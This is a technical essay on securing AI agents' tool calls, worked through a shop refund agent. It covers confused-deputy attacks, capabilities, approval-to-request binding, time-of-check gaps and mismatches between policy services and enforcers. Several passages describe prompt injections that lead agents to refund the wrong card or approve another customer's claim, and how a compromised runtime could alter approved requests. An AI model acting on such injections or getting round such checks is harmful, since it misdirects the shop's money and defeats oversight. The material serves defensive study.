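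Under the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), clients that use authorization over the web send an access token in a header of every request, separate from the arguments, and the server validates the token before it acts. The shop's enforcer can take the query's subject from the validated token, which the model never has to see. A compromised runtime could still misuse the token for cust-310's session, but it couldn't create one for cust-522.

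The Model Context Protocol (MCP) no longer has sessions of its own, so a server that needs to remember a shopping cart between calls gives the agent a handle, such as a cart number, which the agent sends back as an ordinary argument. If the server checks only the handle, anyone who steals or guesses it could open the cart. The MCP guide forbids servers to treat possession of a handle as authentication. It recommends storing each cart under both the handle and the user ID from the verified token, so that a stolen handle doesn't work for another user.

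The policy service usually needs the agent's identity as well as the customer's. In Silverlock's design, each task gets a short-lived credential that encodes "this is agent X, acting for principal H, to do task T". The agent can do only what the template for that kind of task, the person's permissions and the agent service's permissions all allow, and the owner of the data can restrict it further. If the shop's template allows refunds of up to $200 on any order, and cust-310 may claim refunds only on their own orders, the agent may refund up to $200 on those orders.

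The intersection would have broken Tymshare's compiler, and it would also break the shop's enforcer if the shop applied it to everything the enforcer does. For example, the enforcer could not write to the audit log, because no customer has the right to do so. The enforcer should write log entries under its own identity and request refunds under the customer's.

Longer chains of delegation are harder to handle. An agent may call a tool that calls another agent, which then calls a service for the original user. OAuth's token exchange can record earlier actors inside the token, but Silverlock acknowledges that existing methods handle one step of delegation better than many steps or several people. *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, August 2026) makes agent identity a priority area for coming releases.

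### Which premise each remedy removes

Narrower credentials limit the damage by reducing the component's own authority, but the component can still be led to misuse whatever authority remains. If the processor offered a key that could refund only to the original card, nobody could use the enforcer to pay card-77, but an attacker could still make it refund a stranger's order. Tymshare could likewise have given the compiler a right to write only the statistics file. That would have protected the billing file, but a user could still have ruined the statistics by naming (SYSX)STAT as the destination for debugging output.

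Checking each call against the original requester's permissions supplies the missing check. The enforcer still has its broad key and the agent can still name any order, but the policy service refuses the call for order 6044 because cust-310 didn't place that order. The divided design is meant to support this check, which works only if the enforcer always sends the right identity and the policy service has the facts about the order.

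A capability is an unforgeable reference that both names an object and carries the right to use it, so a requester can name only objects it already has the right to use. In Hardy's solution, the compiler holds a capability to the statistics file, and the user supplies another for the debugging output. A user without a capability to the billing file cannot ask the compiler to write there. The compiler uses one capability for statistics and the other for debugging, so it never has to decide whose authority applies.

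### Capabilities against access lists

Most systems instead use access lists, which record who may use each file or other resource. Textbooks often present the two methods as equivalent. A table can show the permitted actions, with a row for each user or program and a column for each resource. An access list is one column of this table, and a program's set of capabilities is one row.

In *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003), Miller, Yee and Shapiro argue that the table hides the difference that matters for confused deputies. With access lists, a program refers to a resource by a name that carries no authority, so the name can come from one party and the authority from another, as happened with the billing file. This can't happen when capabilities are object references, because the same reference identifies the resource and carries the authority to use it.

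Ambient authority is authority that a program exercises without selecting it. A Unix program uses ambient authority when it opens a file, because it presents no particular credential and the request simply succeeds or fails. The shop's payment key is ambient from the agent's side, since the enforcer attaches it automatically. MCP servers that run on the user's own machine and communicate through standard input and output are probably another case, because under the specification, they take their credentials from their environment, so no call has to present one.

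The shop could build something close to a capability. When cust-310's session begins, the policy service finds that card-31 paid for order 5512 and authorizes the enforcer to create an entry for "refunds of up to $150 on order 5512, to card-31". The agent receives a long random reference to that entry. To request a refund, it supplies the reference and an amount. The request takes no card argument, so the agent cannot name card-77. Someone still has to decide that cust-310 may have this refund, but they do so before the agent requests it.

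An owner can keep the power to revoke a capability by giving other programs a reference to a forwarder, which passes requests on until the owner tells it to stop. Miller and colleagues give this answer to the common objection that nobody can take a capability back once another program holds it. The enforcer's entry would work like the forwarder, because deleting the entry would make the agent's reference useless.

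A bigger difficulty for agents is that this reference is text. Miller and colleagues point out that in systems where capabilities are strings of bits, a capability can be sent anywhere that data can. Most of the systems they favour keep capabilities separate from data, but a language model mixes them, and an injected instruction could get it to paste the reference into an email. The shop should therefore also check that the reference belongs to the customer in the session, as MCP recommends for handles. Hardy would probably have disliked this extra check, because he had seen systems add capabilities to older mechanisms and sometimes end up with the disadvantages of both. It still seems worth having for an agent that reads strangers' emails.

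### Talking an agent into the wrong capability

People who work on agents have taken a renewed interest in capabilities. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Delegated Authority Evaluations v1.0 Preview* holds that removing the possibility of confused deputies requires combining the name of a resource with the authority to use it. That may be necessary, but it isn't enough. Suppose one of the shop's employees gives an agent forty refund claims to work through and a capability for each. A customer with a weak claim writes in the complaint that the agent should also approve claim 17, which belongs to a friend. The agent has a genuine capability for claim 17 and might use it to approve the refund.

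Capability researchers accept this. Miller, Yee and Shapiro already warned that a deputy that tries every key on its ring until one works can still be confused. In *Confused deputy*, Karp (2026) asked other researchers whether anyone had proved the attack impossible in a capability system. William Leslie replied that a deputy can put its capabilities in a map and let the client choose one, which is roughly what the refund agent does. Miller answered that the 2003 argument covers only deputies that name things solely by capabilities. Miller added that many normal deputies don't, but that most of those still aren't vulnerable in practice.

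Rajani, Garg and Rezk's *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016) defines a program as free of confused deputy attacks if, for every protected location, either the attacker can't affect the final value the program writes there or the attacker could have written the same value directly. They prove that capabilities stop attacks like the one on the compiler, in which the attacker supplies the reference. But capabilities don't stop attacks in which the deputy already holds the reference and the attacker influences how the deputy uses it. In one of their examples, the deputy writes 41 or 42 to a protected location depending on a yes-or-no value that the attacker controls. Capabilities can prevent every attack only under restrictions that Rajani and colleagues consider too severe for almost any practical program.

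An attacker who controls everything the agent writes can still use only the capabilities the agent holds, so giving it fewer capabilities greatly limits what the attacker can do. The shop could run a separate agent for each claim, with one capability and only that customer's messages. The agent for the weak claim could then be persuaded to approve that claim, if its capability allows it, but not claim 17.

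Checking each call against the original requester's permissions leaves a similar gap. Suppose cust-310 is entitled to a refund on order 5730, a coat, but wants to keep the coat, and an injected instruction makes the agent request the refund anyway. The policy service approves the request because the customer and card are correct and the amount is acceptable. A capability for that refund would have allowed it too. Both remedies limit an attacker to actions the requester is allowed to take, but neither establishes that the requester wanted those actions taken.

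Rajani and colleagues propose tracking where values come from. Their strictest version labels every value with the least trusted party that could have influenced it, including by affecting which steps the program took, and stops the value from being written anywhere that party couldn't write. They prove that this prevents every confused deputy attack in their small programming language, with an exception for influence that the programmer explicitly permits. The exception is necessary because some influence is legitimate, such as the effect of a program's size on what a compiler bills the user. The strict version seems hard to apply to a language model, where anything in the conversation may affect any later choice. After the model read one hostile email, nearly every argument in its tool calls would carry the attacker's label.

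Silverlock has a cruder rule that doesn't require tracing influence through the model. Once an agent has read protected data, the system removes some of its capabilities for the rest of the task. In the example, an agent that has read a company's ledgers loses access to the payment processor and vendor support, but can still post a short summary for the finance team. This is a sensible defence against leaks, but it wouldn't protect the coat order, because a refund to the customer's own card leaks nothing. For that, the shop could ask cust-310 to confirm the order, amount and card on a page that the agent can't alter.

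## Tying an approval to one exact request

The policy service's shortest possible response is `{"decision": true}`, an example from a draft of the AuthZEN specification (OpenID Foundation, 2024). This response doesn't identify the refund, so the enforcer can identify it only from the request that the response answers.

A bare "true" is good enough if the enforcer keeps the request in memory and acts on the answer at once. But a manager may take an hour to approve a large refund, and the agent runtime may store the request until then and send it again. Or the shop may run several enforcers, so that one requests approval and another makes the payment. The system then needs a way to match approvals to requests, because a bare "true" matches any request.

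Suppose the agent asks for a $150 refund on order 5512 to card-31, the card that paid, and the policy service approves. A compromised runtime could then send the approval to the enforcer with the same order and amount but with card-77 as the destination, and the form check would pass. The runtime could also send the original request twice, and the shop would pay out $300.

### The gap between check and use

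Programmers call this kind of weakness time of check to time of use, or TOCTOU. MITRE's *Time-of-check Time-of-use (TOCTOU) Race Condition* defines it as a case where a program checks the state of a resource before using it, but the state can change in between and invalidate the check. In a classic example, a symbolic link changes after the program checks a path and before it opens the file.

Agents make the gap longer because a model must interpret one tool's result before it calls the next tool. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) examined 66 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle email, banking and similar work. They judged that 56 had a step that relied on something an earlier step had read, which creates an opportunity for an attack but doesn't mean one occurred. In one group of tasks, the two calls were 1.7 seconds apart on average, and merging them into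 a single tool cut this to 0.07 seconds.

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories about failures in real products, namely the agents Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. The vendors have since fixed all of these faults. In five of them, something changed after the approval. For example, OpenClaw would run an approved script even if someone had rewritten it in the meantime. In the other twelve, nothing changed, but the approval had never covered what the product did. Cursor, for instance, showed the user a command with some of its arguments hidden. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so they don't show how common the problem is elsewhere. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey from July, found only two papers on time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) flaws.

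The gap can cause errors even without an attacker. Santos-Grueiro tested LangChain's approval step, which matches a reviewer's answers to the waiting calls by list order. In one test, five models each requested two changes to the same support ticket in one message, and a scripted reviewer approved both for version 7 of the ticket. The first change created version 8, which the reviewer had not seen. LangChain still made the second change for all five models.

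### SecureClaw's protocol

In *SecureClaw*, Ma and Schmid close this gap with a protocol they call PREVIEW-COMMIT. The runtime first submits an action for approval (the preview) and then asks for its execution (the commit). SecureClaw's gateway prepares each request for the policy service, a job that the shop's enforcer could do itself. The $150 refund would go through these steps:

1. The runtime proposes the action and its inputs. The gateway adds the caller and session, which it has authenticated itself, and any other context that affects the outcome, such as the version of the order record.
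2. The gateway writes the request in canonical form, a single fixed way of writing it, so that equal requests have equal bytes.
3. The gateway computes a digest of the canonical form with HMAC-SHA256, a standard method for turning a message and a secret key into a 256-bit code. Any change to the message changes the code unpredictably, and nobody can compute the code without the key.
4. The policy service evaluates the request. Its approval contains the digest, the decision, a timestamp and a fresh identifier for this action. It also carries an authentication code, made with a second key, so that nobody can alter the approval unnoticed.
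5. At commit, the enforcer receives the request and the approval. It writes the request in canonical form again, recomputes the digest and compares it with the one in the approval.
6. The enforcer checks the approval's authentication code, decision and timestamp, and checks that nobody has used the action identifier before. If the action needs a user's confirmation, the confirmation must be for the same digest.
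7. If every check passes, the enforcer makes the refund. If any check fails, it refuses.

In symbols, the digest is h = HMAC(k, Canon(ρ)), where ρ is the full request and k is the secret key. The canonical form of the refund might look like this:

```
action=issue_refund
amount=150.00
caller=cust-310
destination=card-31
order=5512
order_version=4
session=s-88
```

Suppose its digest begins with `9c41`. After the approval, the runtime replaces card-31 with card-77. The enforcer's canonical form now has a different destination line, so its digest begins with `e07b` instead. The approval still contains `9c41`, so the enforcer refuses the request. The runtime can't put a new digest into the approval because it doesn't have the key for the approval's authentication code.

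If the runtime sends the original request twice, the second attempt fails because the enforcer has already used that action identifier. If the runtime saves the approval until the next day, the request fails because the timestamp is too old.

*aiAuthZ* (2026) authenticates users' messages in a similar way and by default accepts timestamps within 300 seconds. It looks up and records each one-time value in a single step, so two copies that arrive together can't both pass. But its authentication code covers the user's message, not the tool call. A call must include the identifier of a recent message, which ties it to a person who was present but not to a specific amount or card.

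### The theorem and its premises

Ma and Schmid prove a bound on how often this can go wrong. They assume an attacker who controls the whole runtime, can request as many previews as they like and can submit any commits. The attacker wins if the enforcer accepts a request that the policy service never approved, a request that differs from the approved one, or the same approval a second time. Theorem 1 gives the bound:

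```
Pr[attacker wins]  ≤  Adv_MAC  +  ε_bind(q)
```

Adv_MAC is the chance of forging the approval's authentication code. ε_bind(q) is the chance that any two of q different requests have the same digest. If the digests behave like random 256-bit numbers, the chance of a match among a trillion requests is less than one in 10^53.

If nobody forged the approval, the policy service issued it for some digest h. If no two requests share a digest, the request at the enforcer is the one the policy service evaluated. The timestamp and the action identifier rule out late and repeated use of the approval.

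*Agenra* (2026) presents a language for agent policies. The version written in Lean, a programming language and proof checker, compares the whole approved call with the whole proposed call instead of using digests, so there is no collision term. Each approval covers one call, and the agent uses it up even if the tool then fails.

The cryptography is therefore the strongest part of the design. The theorem has eight premises, and most of them are about ordinary engineering.

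| Premise | What could happen in the shop without it |
|---|---|
| Nobody can forge the authentication code | The attacker writes an approval for any refund |
| Both sides use the same canonical form, and equal forms mean equal effects | The enforcer refuses valid refunds, or one approval fits two different refunds |
| The canonical form contains every field that affects the outcome | The attacker changes a missing field after the approval |
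| Different requests almost never share a digest | An approval for a small refund also fits a large one |
| A user's confirmation belongs to one exact request | A customer's click on a $20 refund releases $150 |
| The enforcer checks that the approval is recent | An approval from before the shop lowered its limit still works |
| The enforcer checks and records each identifier in one step, and the record survives a crash | Two copies sent together both pass, or a restarted enforcer pays again |
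| Every refund goes through the enforcer | The runtime calls the card processor directly |

The premises about the canonical form seem the easiest to break by accident. Suppose the shop starts selling in pounds, and a developer adds a `currency` field to the refund tool but forgets to add it to the canonical form. The policy service approves a refund of 150 dollars. If the runtime then changes the currency to pounds, the digest stays the same, so every check passes and the shop pays out 150 pounds. A safer canonical form would include all fields by default, and the enforcer would refuse any request with a field it didn't recognise.

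The two sides must also agree on what the bytes mean, and real programs often interpret the same message differently. A canonical form can also treat different actions as the same. *Faramesh* turns a call to `deploy` the payments service and a differently worded call to `release` it into the same canonical action with the same hash. This is convenient as long as the two calls do the same thing, but if `release` also notified customers, an approval to deploy would cover the notification too.

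A field can also stay the same while the thing it refers to changes, as with OpenClaw's rewritten script. SecureClaw therefore requires the canonical form to include version numbers for anything that can change. The enforcer or the service behind it must then compare the version in the request with the current one, because the digest shows only that nobody edited the request.

Santos-Grueiro argues that the service should make this comparison, and confirm that the approval still stands, in the same indivisible step as the change. Checking just before the change shortens the gap between the two but doesn't eliminate it. In a test with separate approval and ticket services, a last-minute check caught approvals that the owner had already withdrawn, but missed every one withdrawn between the check and the write.

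### Shared keys and signatures

SecureClaw protects each approval with a code computed using a key that the policy service and the enforcer share. The enforcer verifies the code by recomputing it, so it can also create valid approvals. If the shop had ten enforcers with the same key, someone who broke into one could write approvals that the other nine would accept. The logs would also be less useful in a dispute, because no one could tell from them whether an approval came from the policy service or from an enforcer.

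With a public-key signature, enforcers can use the public key to verify approvals but not to create them. The approval must still contain the digest, because a signed "true" would fit any request. In the theorem, the chance of forging a signature would replace the chance of forging the authentication code, and the other premises would stay the same.

The digest also uses a shared key, so an outside auditor needs that key to check which request an approval covers. An ordinary hash would avoid this, since anyone can compute it, and it would still satisfy the proof, which only needs collisions to be rare. But it would reveal more, because a refund has few plausible amounts and cards, and someone who saw the hash could try them all until one matched.

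Signatures do nothing for the money behind a compromised enforcer, which can pay any card without an approval.

### When one approval leads to two refunds

A single-use approval works only once, but the agent may get another. Suppose the enforcer makes the $150 refund and the processor's reply gets lost. The agent sees a timeout and requests the refund again. In SecureClaw, each preview produces a fresh action identifier, so the second request would get a valid new approval unless the policy service had a record of the first refund.

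In *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) found that agents repeated an equivalent call in 39.8% of 10,152 trials where the outcome of an action was uncertain. The trials covered three families of models, and the rate was highest, at 58%, when the acknowledgement was lost. Every trial involved a failure, so the rate in normal work would be much lower. But a system that tracked only individual tokens issued a new token for every repeated request.

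The proposed remedy, CapLease, keeps a lasting record for each pairing of a user's confirmation with an exact action. If it receives a second approval request for the same pairing, it finds the existing record and grants no new permission. Before acting, the enforcer marks the record as "prepared" and creates an idempotency key. If the reply is lost, the enforcer retries with the same key, and the processor returns the earlier result without paying twice.

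Xu and colleagues killed and restarted the system's processes in 12,000 tests. They found no duplicate effects when the receiving service respected the key, but did find duplicates when it didn't. A version that kept the same records on a central server and issued no detailed tokens was equally safe, so the protection comes from the records. CapLease also depends on a good canonical form, because the agent may word its second request differently. With rules written for each tool, CapLease failed to recognise 0.9% of equivalent calls, down from 13.9%.

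*AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) follows one approval through to its final result. The user approves a list of exact actions. For each one, AID-Guard links the proposed request to a transaction, reserves one use from the user's allowance and issues a single-use capability. The enforcer claims the capability, and the system then sends its own stored copy of the request, so a later edit by the agent has no effect. If the approval depends on something that can change, the receiving service must also confirm that it is still the approved version.

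When a reply gets lost, AID-Guard keeps the reservation and allows a replacement only after the receiving service has shown that the first attempt had no effect and has blocked it from taking effect later. Tong and colleagues tried this with Stripe's test mode. In 30 trials, Stripe cancelled the first payment and rejected later attempts to confirm it, after which exactly one replacement went through. Another 210 trials, covering retries, altered requests and similar cases, all ended as predicted. If a service can't permanently block the first attempt, AID-Guard can't offer a safe replacement, so that use of the approval still counts until someone finds out what happened.

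Tong and colleagues also submitted 44 attacks as if the agent were fully compromised. AID-Guard blocked all of them and allowed 44 matching legitimate proposals. However, agents completed fewer harmless AgentDojo tasks with AID-Guard. DeepSeek V4 Flash dropped from 41 of 48 tasks to 20, and Qwen3 Max from 42 to 25. Most of the additional failures came from calls to a permitted tool with arguments that didn't exactly match the approved ones.

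In a separate run, the models completed more tasks with a looser form of approval, which fixed the types of the arguments and allowed three uses. DeepSeek completed 22 tasks, against 12 with exact approvals in the same run, and Qwen completed 26, against 17. None of the 864 attack trials in that run caused harm. The prototype more than doubled the median time per action, from 2.9 seconds to 6.8 seconds.

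### Approving a range of requests

Exact approval works better for a $150 refund than for hundreds of small decisions an agent makes each day. In *Mandato*, Racioppi (2026) proposes signed mandates that cover a range of calls. A mandate specifies the person or organisation granting it, the agent, the permitted tools, limits on their arguments and the period of validity. It can also cap a total, such as $2,000 in refunds per day, and require a person to confirm certain calls. If an agent delegates part of its work, the new mandate can only be narrower than the original.

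The person or organisation granting the mandate signs it with a private key. The signature is evidence of who authorised the agent, which SecureClaw's shared-key approvals can't provide. Racioppi models the mandate on a contract in Italian civil law so that lawyers and auditors can read it. A proxy between the agent and its tools checks each call and refuses any that the mandate doesn't cover.

Anyone who controls the agent can choose any action the mandate allows. If the mandate allows refunds of up to $200 to any of several cards, the agent can switch a refund from card-31 to card-77. Mandato's limits on arguments are deliberately simple, such as a fixed value, a list or a range. To restrict a refund to the right card, the shop would need a new mandate for each order, as it would with a schema's list of cards, and that would be close to an exact approval. Racioppi has published a design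 and a plan for measuring it, but no results yet.

### What the tests of SecureClaw measured

SecureClaw has the most direct test of request binding. Ma and Schmid wrote 25 hostile commits that changed the recipient after approval, moved an approval to another session, altered its authentication code, or used it late or twice. The enforcer refused all 25 and accepted four valid commits. In a separate payment example, it blocked an increase from $100 to $10,000, a new recipient, a forged approval and a repeat. With the enforcer's checks turned off, all four went through. Ma and Schmid designed the checks and wrote the attacks, so these results mainly show that the program follows the protocol.

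SecureClaw was then tested on two public benchmarks with gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. On AgentDojo, prompt injections succeeded in 31.5% of 629 attacked tasks without a defence and in 0.64% (four tasks) with SecureClaw. The share of harmless tasks the agent completed fell from 70.1% to 60.8%. CaMeL, which runs an agent's plan in a restricted interpreter, stopped every attack on the same tasks, but the agent completed only 29.9% of the harmless ones.

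On Agent Security Bench (ASB), another collection of prompt injections, attacks succeeded in 91.65% of 2,000 cases without a defence and in none with SecureClaw. With SecureClaw, no attacks succeeded against four other models, including GPT-5.6-Luna, in 2,000 cases each. Faramesh also stopped every ASB attack, but the agent using it completed 3.7% of the tasks, compared with 88.9% for SecureClaw. Part of the difference comes from SecureClaw's refusals, which suggest a safe next step. Turning these suggestions off in a sample of 50 tasks reduced the completion rate from 86% to 70%.

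The benchmarks test the policy more than they test request binding. Their attacks get the model to propose a harmful call, which the policy service can refuse without a digest. Ma and Schmid didn't test the same policy without the digest, but it might have done nearly as well on both benchmarks. The digest is meant to catch a runtime that changes a request after approval, and only the 25 hostile commits and the payment example tested that.

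The policy had allowed all four attacks that succeeded on AgentDojo. In three, the kind of action was acceptable, but the attacker had chosen the person it involved. In the fourth, the agent made a permitted change to the wrong item in a workspace. Ma and Schmid say their theorem does not cover such cases, because the enforcer executed exactly what the policy service had approved. They suggest more detailed rules about which people and objects each action may involve.

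AID-Guard's experiments avoided this problem because Tong and colleagues took the approved actions from the benchmark's correct answers. A real shop has to write its own rules. If a rule allowed refunds to "any card on file" instead of "the card that paid", the policy service would approve a refund to card-77, the wrong card. The digest would match, the signature would be valid, and the log would contain proof that the shop had approved the refund.

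## When the two sides read the same request differently

A matching digest shows that nobody altered a request after its approval, but the policy service and the enforcer may still have interpreted the request differently. A refund request, for example, takes several forms: the agent's tool call, the enforcer's query to the policy service, and the enforcer's instruction to the card processor. The code that translates between these forms can drop or change details. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) observes that restrictions can disappear between components even when each one enforces its own rules correctly.

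### Interpretation, coverage and defaults

The two sides disagree over interpretation when they give the same bytes different meanings. Suppose a customer bought a $1,200 sofa, and the agent requests a refund with `"amount": 900`. The person who wrote the shop's policy assumed amounts are in cents, so the policy service treats this as $9 and approves it. The developer who connected the enforcer to the card processor assumed dollars, so the shop pays out $900. The digest still matches because the bytes are identical.

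The format can also be ambiguous. Tool calls are usually sent as JSON, a text format for structured data. A badly written or malicious program can write the same field twice, as in `{"amount": 90, "amount": 900}`. Some JSON readers keep the first value and others keep the last.

A coverage gap occurs when the policy service doesn't receive a field that its rule needs. Suppose the refund tool at first always refunded the original card, so the enforcer's query included only the order and the amount. The shop later adds a `destination` argument and a rule that checks it against the order, but nobody updates the query. The rule is correct, but the policy service can't make the comparison because it never receives the destination.

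Some products limit by design what an authorization check covers. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells a gateway that checks calls to MCP tools against a policy. In one AWS example, a refund call with an order number and an amount of 450 becomes an authorization request containing the user's identity, the tool's name, the gateway and those two arguments. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, the only context available to a rule is the tool's input parameters. A rule can cap the amount or require a certain role, but this request doesn't show who placed the order or which card paid for it. A shop using the gateway would have to check those facts elsewhere, perhaps in the refund tool.

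The two sides can disagree over defaults if a rule counts as passed when a value it needs is missing. Suppose the shop lets the agent request a full refund by leaving out the amount, and one of the shop's rules refuses amounts above $200. The agent requests a refund on a $480 order without giving an amount. The rule has nothing to compare, so the policy service approves the request. The card processor treats the missing amount as the whole payment and returns $480.

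Gaps in coverage are much more dangerous when the default is to allow requests. If the destination rule refused every request that lacked a destination, all refunds would stop and someone would quickly fix the translation. If the rule allowed those requests, refunds would keep going through, including those to the wrong card.

### CrowdStrike's twenty-first field

A mismatch of this kind caused a worldwide computer failure in July 2024, after an update from the security company CrowdStrike. No AI agent was involved. Microsoft estimated that the failure affected about 8.5 million Windows devices, and TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* describes major disruption at hospitals and airlines.

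CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor watches a computer for signs of an attack. The company sends it new detection rules from the cloud, and the sensor's Content Interpreter applies them. Before CrowdStrike releases a rule, a separate program, the Content Validator, checks it against a written definition of that type of rule.

In February 2024, CrowdStrike added a type of rule whose definition listed 21 input fields, but the code on the sensor supplied only 20. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the mismatch got through testing because the rules in a fixed set of 12 automated test cases all had a wildcard, which matches any value, in the 21st field. The interpreter therefore never had to read that field. The first rules sent to customers had the same wildcard, and CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024) says the four updates released in March and April worked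 as expected.

On July 19, the company released a rule that tested the 21st input field. The validator accepted it because the definition specified 21 inputs. The interpreter had a list of only 20, so when it tried to read the 21st, it read memory past the end of the list. This crashed Windows because this part of the sensor runs in the Windows kernel.

The shop could make the same mistake with its destination rule. A policy editor that checks new rules against the tool's schema would accept a rule about the destination because the schema has that field, even if the enforcer never sends it. This causes no problem while the rule allows "any card", but it does once somebody changes the rule to "the card that paid". CrowdStrike's mismatch crashed its sensor, which made the failure obvious, whereas a policy service with a permissive default would keep approving refunds without checking the destination.

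CrowdStrike first added a check that compares the number of fields on both sides whenever it builds the sensor, which would have caught the error in February. It also made the interpreter check the length of its list before reading from it, added tests with a real condition in every field, and began testing each new rule in the interpreter itself. New rules now go to a small group of machines first.

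### One policy checked in four places

A company may check agents' actions in several places and expect one policy to mean the same thing in all of them. Shaw (2026), in *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, tested this on Oathpost, a system for controlling agents that Shaw built. Oathpost has four enforcers, all connected to one policy service:

- a wrapper around each tool, inside the agent's own program;
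- a gateway in front of an MCP server;
- a proxy that inspects the agent's web traffic;
- a hook, a small program that a coding agent runs before each tool call.

Shaw took 180 cases from Oathpost's own test suite and generated another 1,360 that varied details programs often handle differently, such as very large numbers, look-alike letters and unusual spellings of network addresses. Shaw sent each case through every enforcer that could carry it and compared the outcome with the wrapper's. The comparison covered the decision, the verdict of every rule, and any change the policy service made to the arguments. A recorder captured the exact query and response between each enforcer and the policy service, and a dummy tool recorded whether the call went ahead.

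The 1,865 comparisons in each full run showed no difference. This is less surprising because all four enforcers query the same policy service, so only their translations could disagree. Shaw also built the system, wrote the tests and analysed the results alone, and has not yet released Oathpost's source code. The agreement may therefore not hold for other products, particularly those whose enforcers come from different vendors.

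In five generated cases, the hook stopped before any comparison took place. It first measured the size of the input with a software library that accepts a narrower range of integers than the policy service does. When the library rejected a number, the hook reported that the input was too large and did not consult the policy service. The other three enforcers sent the same calls to the policy service, which refused them and recorded why.

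The consequences depended on the fail mode, which sets what happens when no usable decision is available. When set to fail closed, the hook refused the call but gave the wrong reason and left no record of a decision. It would also have refused a harmless call containing such a number. When set to fail open, which is Oathpost's default even for policies meant to block actions, the hook gave no verdict and only added one to a count of missing records. Whether the call then ran depended on the coding agent's own permission system. Shaw tested the hook by itself with a stand-in for the policy service, so the experiment doesn't show what a real coding agent would have done.

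The policy and the policy service were both correct. Only the generated test cases exposed the fault, because none of the hand-written ones contained such an integer. Shaw advises looking closely at any check an enforcer makes before it consults the policy service, because the check contains assumptions about what the service will accept. Form checks are of this kind, and every thin enforcer has them.

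### What each route could carry

The 1,865 comparisons covered only cases that an enforcer could pass on faithfully. Of the 1,540 cases the policy service could evaluate, the gateway and the hook could each pass on fewer than a quarter this way. Shaw separated limits of the product from limits of the test, where the enforcer might pass on a case if the test program used it differently.

| Enforcer | Cases compared | Cases it could not carry | Because of the product | Because of the test only |
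|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP gateway | 345 | 1,195 (78%) | 317 | 878 |
| Web proxy | 1,173 | 367 (24%) | 367 | 0 |
| Hook | 347 | 1,188 (77%) | 331 | 857 |

The hook's row leaves out the five cases without a decision. If we count only product limits, the three enforcers look much more alike, and each is unable to carry 21% to 24% of the cases. Shaw separated out the product limits by reading the code and hasn't run the additional cases to confirm the split.

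Some of the product's limits are deliberate. The proxy refuses odd spellings of a web address because it works out the address itself, which is safer than trusting the caller. Other limits are gaps. The gateway, the proxy and the hook all lack a way to pass on a credential's expiry time, and a plain web request has no place to record who delegated authority to whom. The shop's $200 limit would probably be safe on any of these routes, since the gateway and the proxy carried all 266 cases about argument values and the hook carried all but five. A rule about delegated authority would be less safe, since the gateway and the proxy each carried only eight of 336 such cases and the hook carried 14.

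Oathpost also treats a rule that restricts network destinations as "not applicable" when a call arrives without a destination, so the call can go ahead. This is true even of a list of permitted destinations, where one would expect a missing value to fail. Two of the suite's own test cases require this behaviour, so it is a design choice. An operator who writes such a list and deploys only an MCP gateway, without configuring how it finds each tool's destination, gets no control over destinations. The audit record does show that the rule didn't apply.

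Shaw then deliberately introduced faults into the enforcers. One fault removed the arguments from every question before it reached the policy service. This could affect 217 cases, but it changed the policy service's answer in only 120. In the other 97, Shaw could detect the loss only by comparing the recorded question with the original call. Another fault removed the destination from the proxy's questions. It was even harder to detect from the answers, which changed in only 46 of 131 cases.

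An enforcer that drops the shop's `destination` field would pass a test that compares only decisions, as long as no current rule uses that field. It would then fail once somebody added a rule that did, much as CrowdStrike's sensor failed.

### Running what the policy service approved

Differences in interpretation also affect commercial products. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) found that the approval checks in eight coding agents could read a command differently from the shell that ran it.

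Li proposes interpreting the command only once. A tool called ShellPlan translates it into a structured plan, checks the plan, and runs it without passing the original text to a shell. In a benchmark with ten models, attacks succeeded in 62 of 90 trials without protection and in none with ShellPlan. With ShellPlan, the agents also finished fewer harmless tasks, 74 out of 100 compared with 93 without it. ShellPlan accepts only a restricted part of the shell's language and refers other commands to a person. The smaller models had the most trouble staying within that part. The check took about a thousandth of a second per task.

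The shop can apply the same idea by having the enforcer build its instruction to the card processor from the canonical form that the policy service approved. The enforcer should discard the runtime's text. If the agent wrote `amount` twice, the canonical form would contain only one of the values, and both the policy service and the processor would use that value. AID-Guard does something similar when it sends its own stored copy of an approved request.

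This makes the enforcer less thin, because it now needs code to construct every kind of action, and somebody has to update that code whenever a tool changes. It also can't resolve the confusion between cents and dollars, since the processor still interprets the number in its own unit. Renaming the field to `amount_cents` would help more.

### Using a common canonical form

A canonical form can also put differently expressed requests into the same format. *Faramesh* rewrites each proposed action into a fixed set of fields, including who is acting, the operation, the object and its parameters. The policy applies to this form, so an agent can't avoid a rule about deployments by calling a deployment a release, as long as the translation maps both names to the same operation.

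Whoever designs the translation has to decide which differences between requests matter. In Faramesh's own example, three versions of a request to send an email that reads "ok" all get the same hash. Two differ only in the order of their fields, while the third has an extra space after "ok" and an additional field with an empty value. Ignoring these differences is harmless in this email, but a space can matter in a password or a file name, and some tools erase the existing value when they receive an empty one.

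In a test with 10,000 requests, Faramesh gave the same hash to every request with the same intent. This shows that the translation is consistent, but a translation that dropped the refund amount would pass too. A better test would also include pairs of requests that should get different hashes. Faramesh rightly counts the translation code among the parts that users have to trust, because a mistake there affects every rule.

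Merging requests can also cause problems for honest customers. Faramesh uses the hash to stop duplicate actions unless the policy allows them. If a customer returned two identical $25 shirts from one order on different days, the second refund would look like a repeat of the first unless the canonical form included something like an item number.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents*, deal with agents that can do the same thing in several ways, such as sharing a document by clicking through a window, typing a command, running a script, calling the application's programming interface or using MCP. For each route, a programmer writes a translator that turns the request into a description of its effect, with ten required fields such as the recipient, quantity and purpose. Incomplete or ambiguous requests are not approved. The translator must also fill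 in default values before the policy service decides. In the sofa shop, the translator would fill in the missing amount as $480 before the $200 rule applied.

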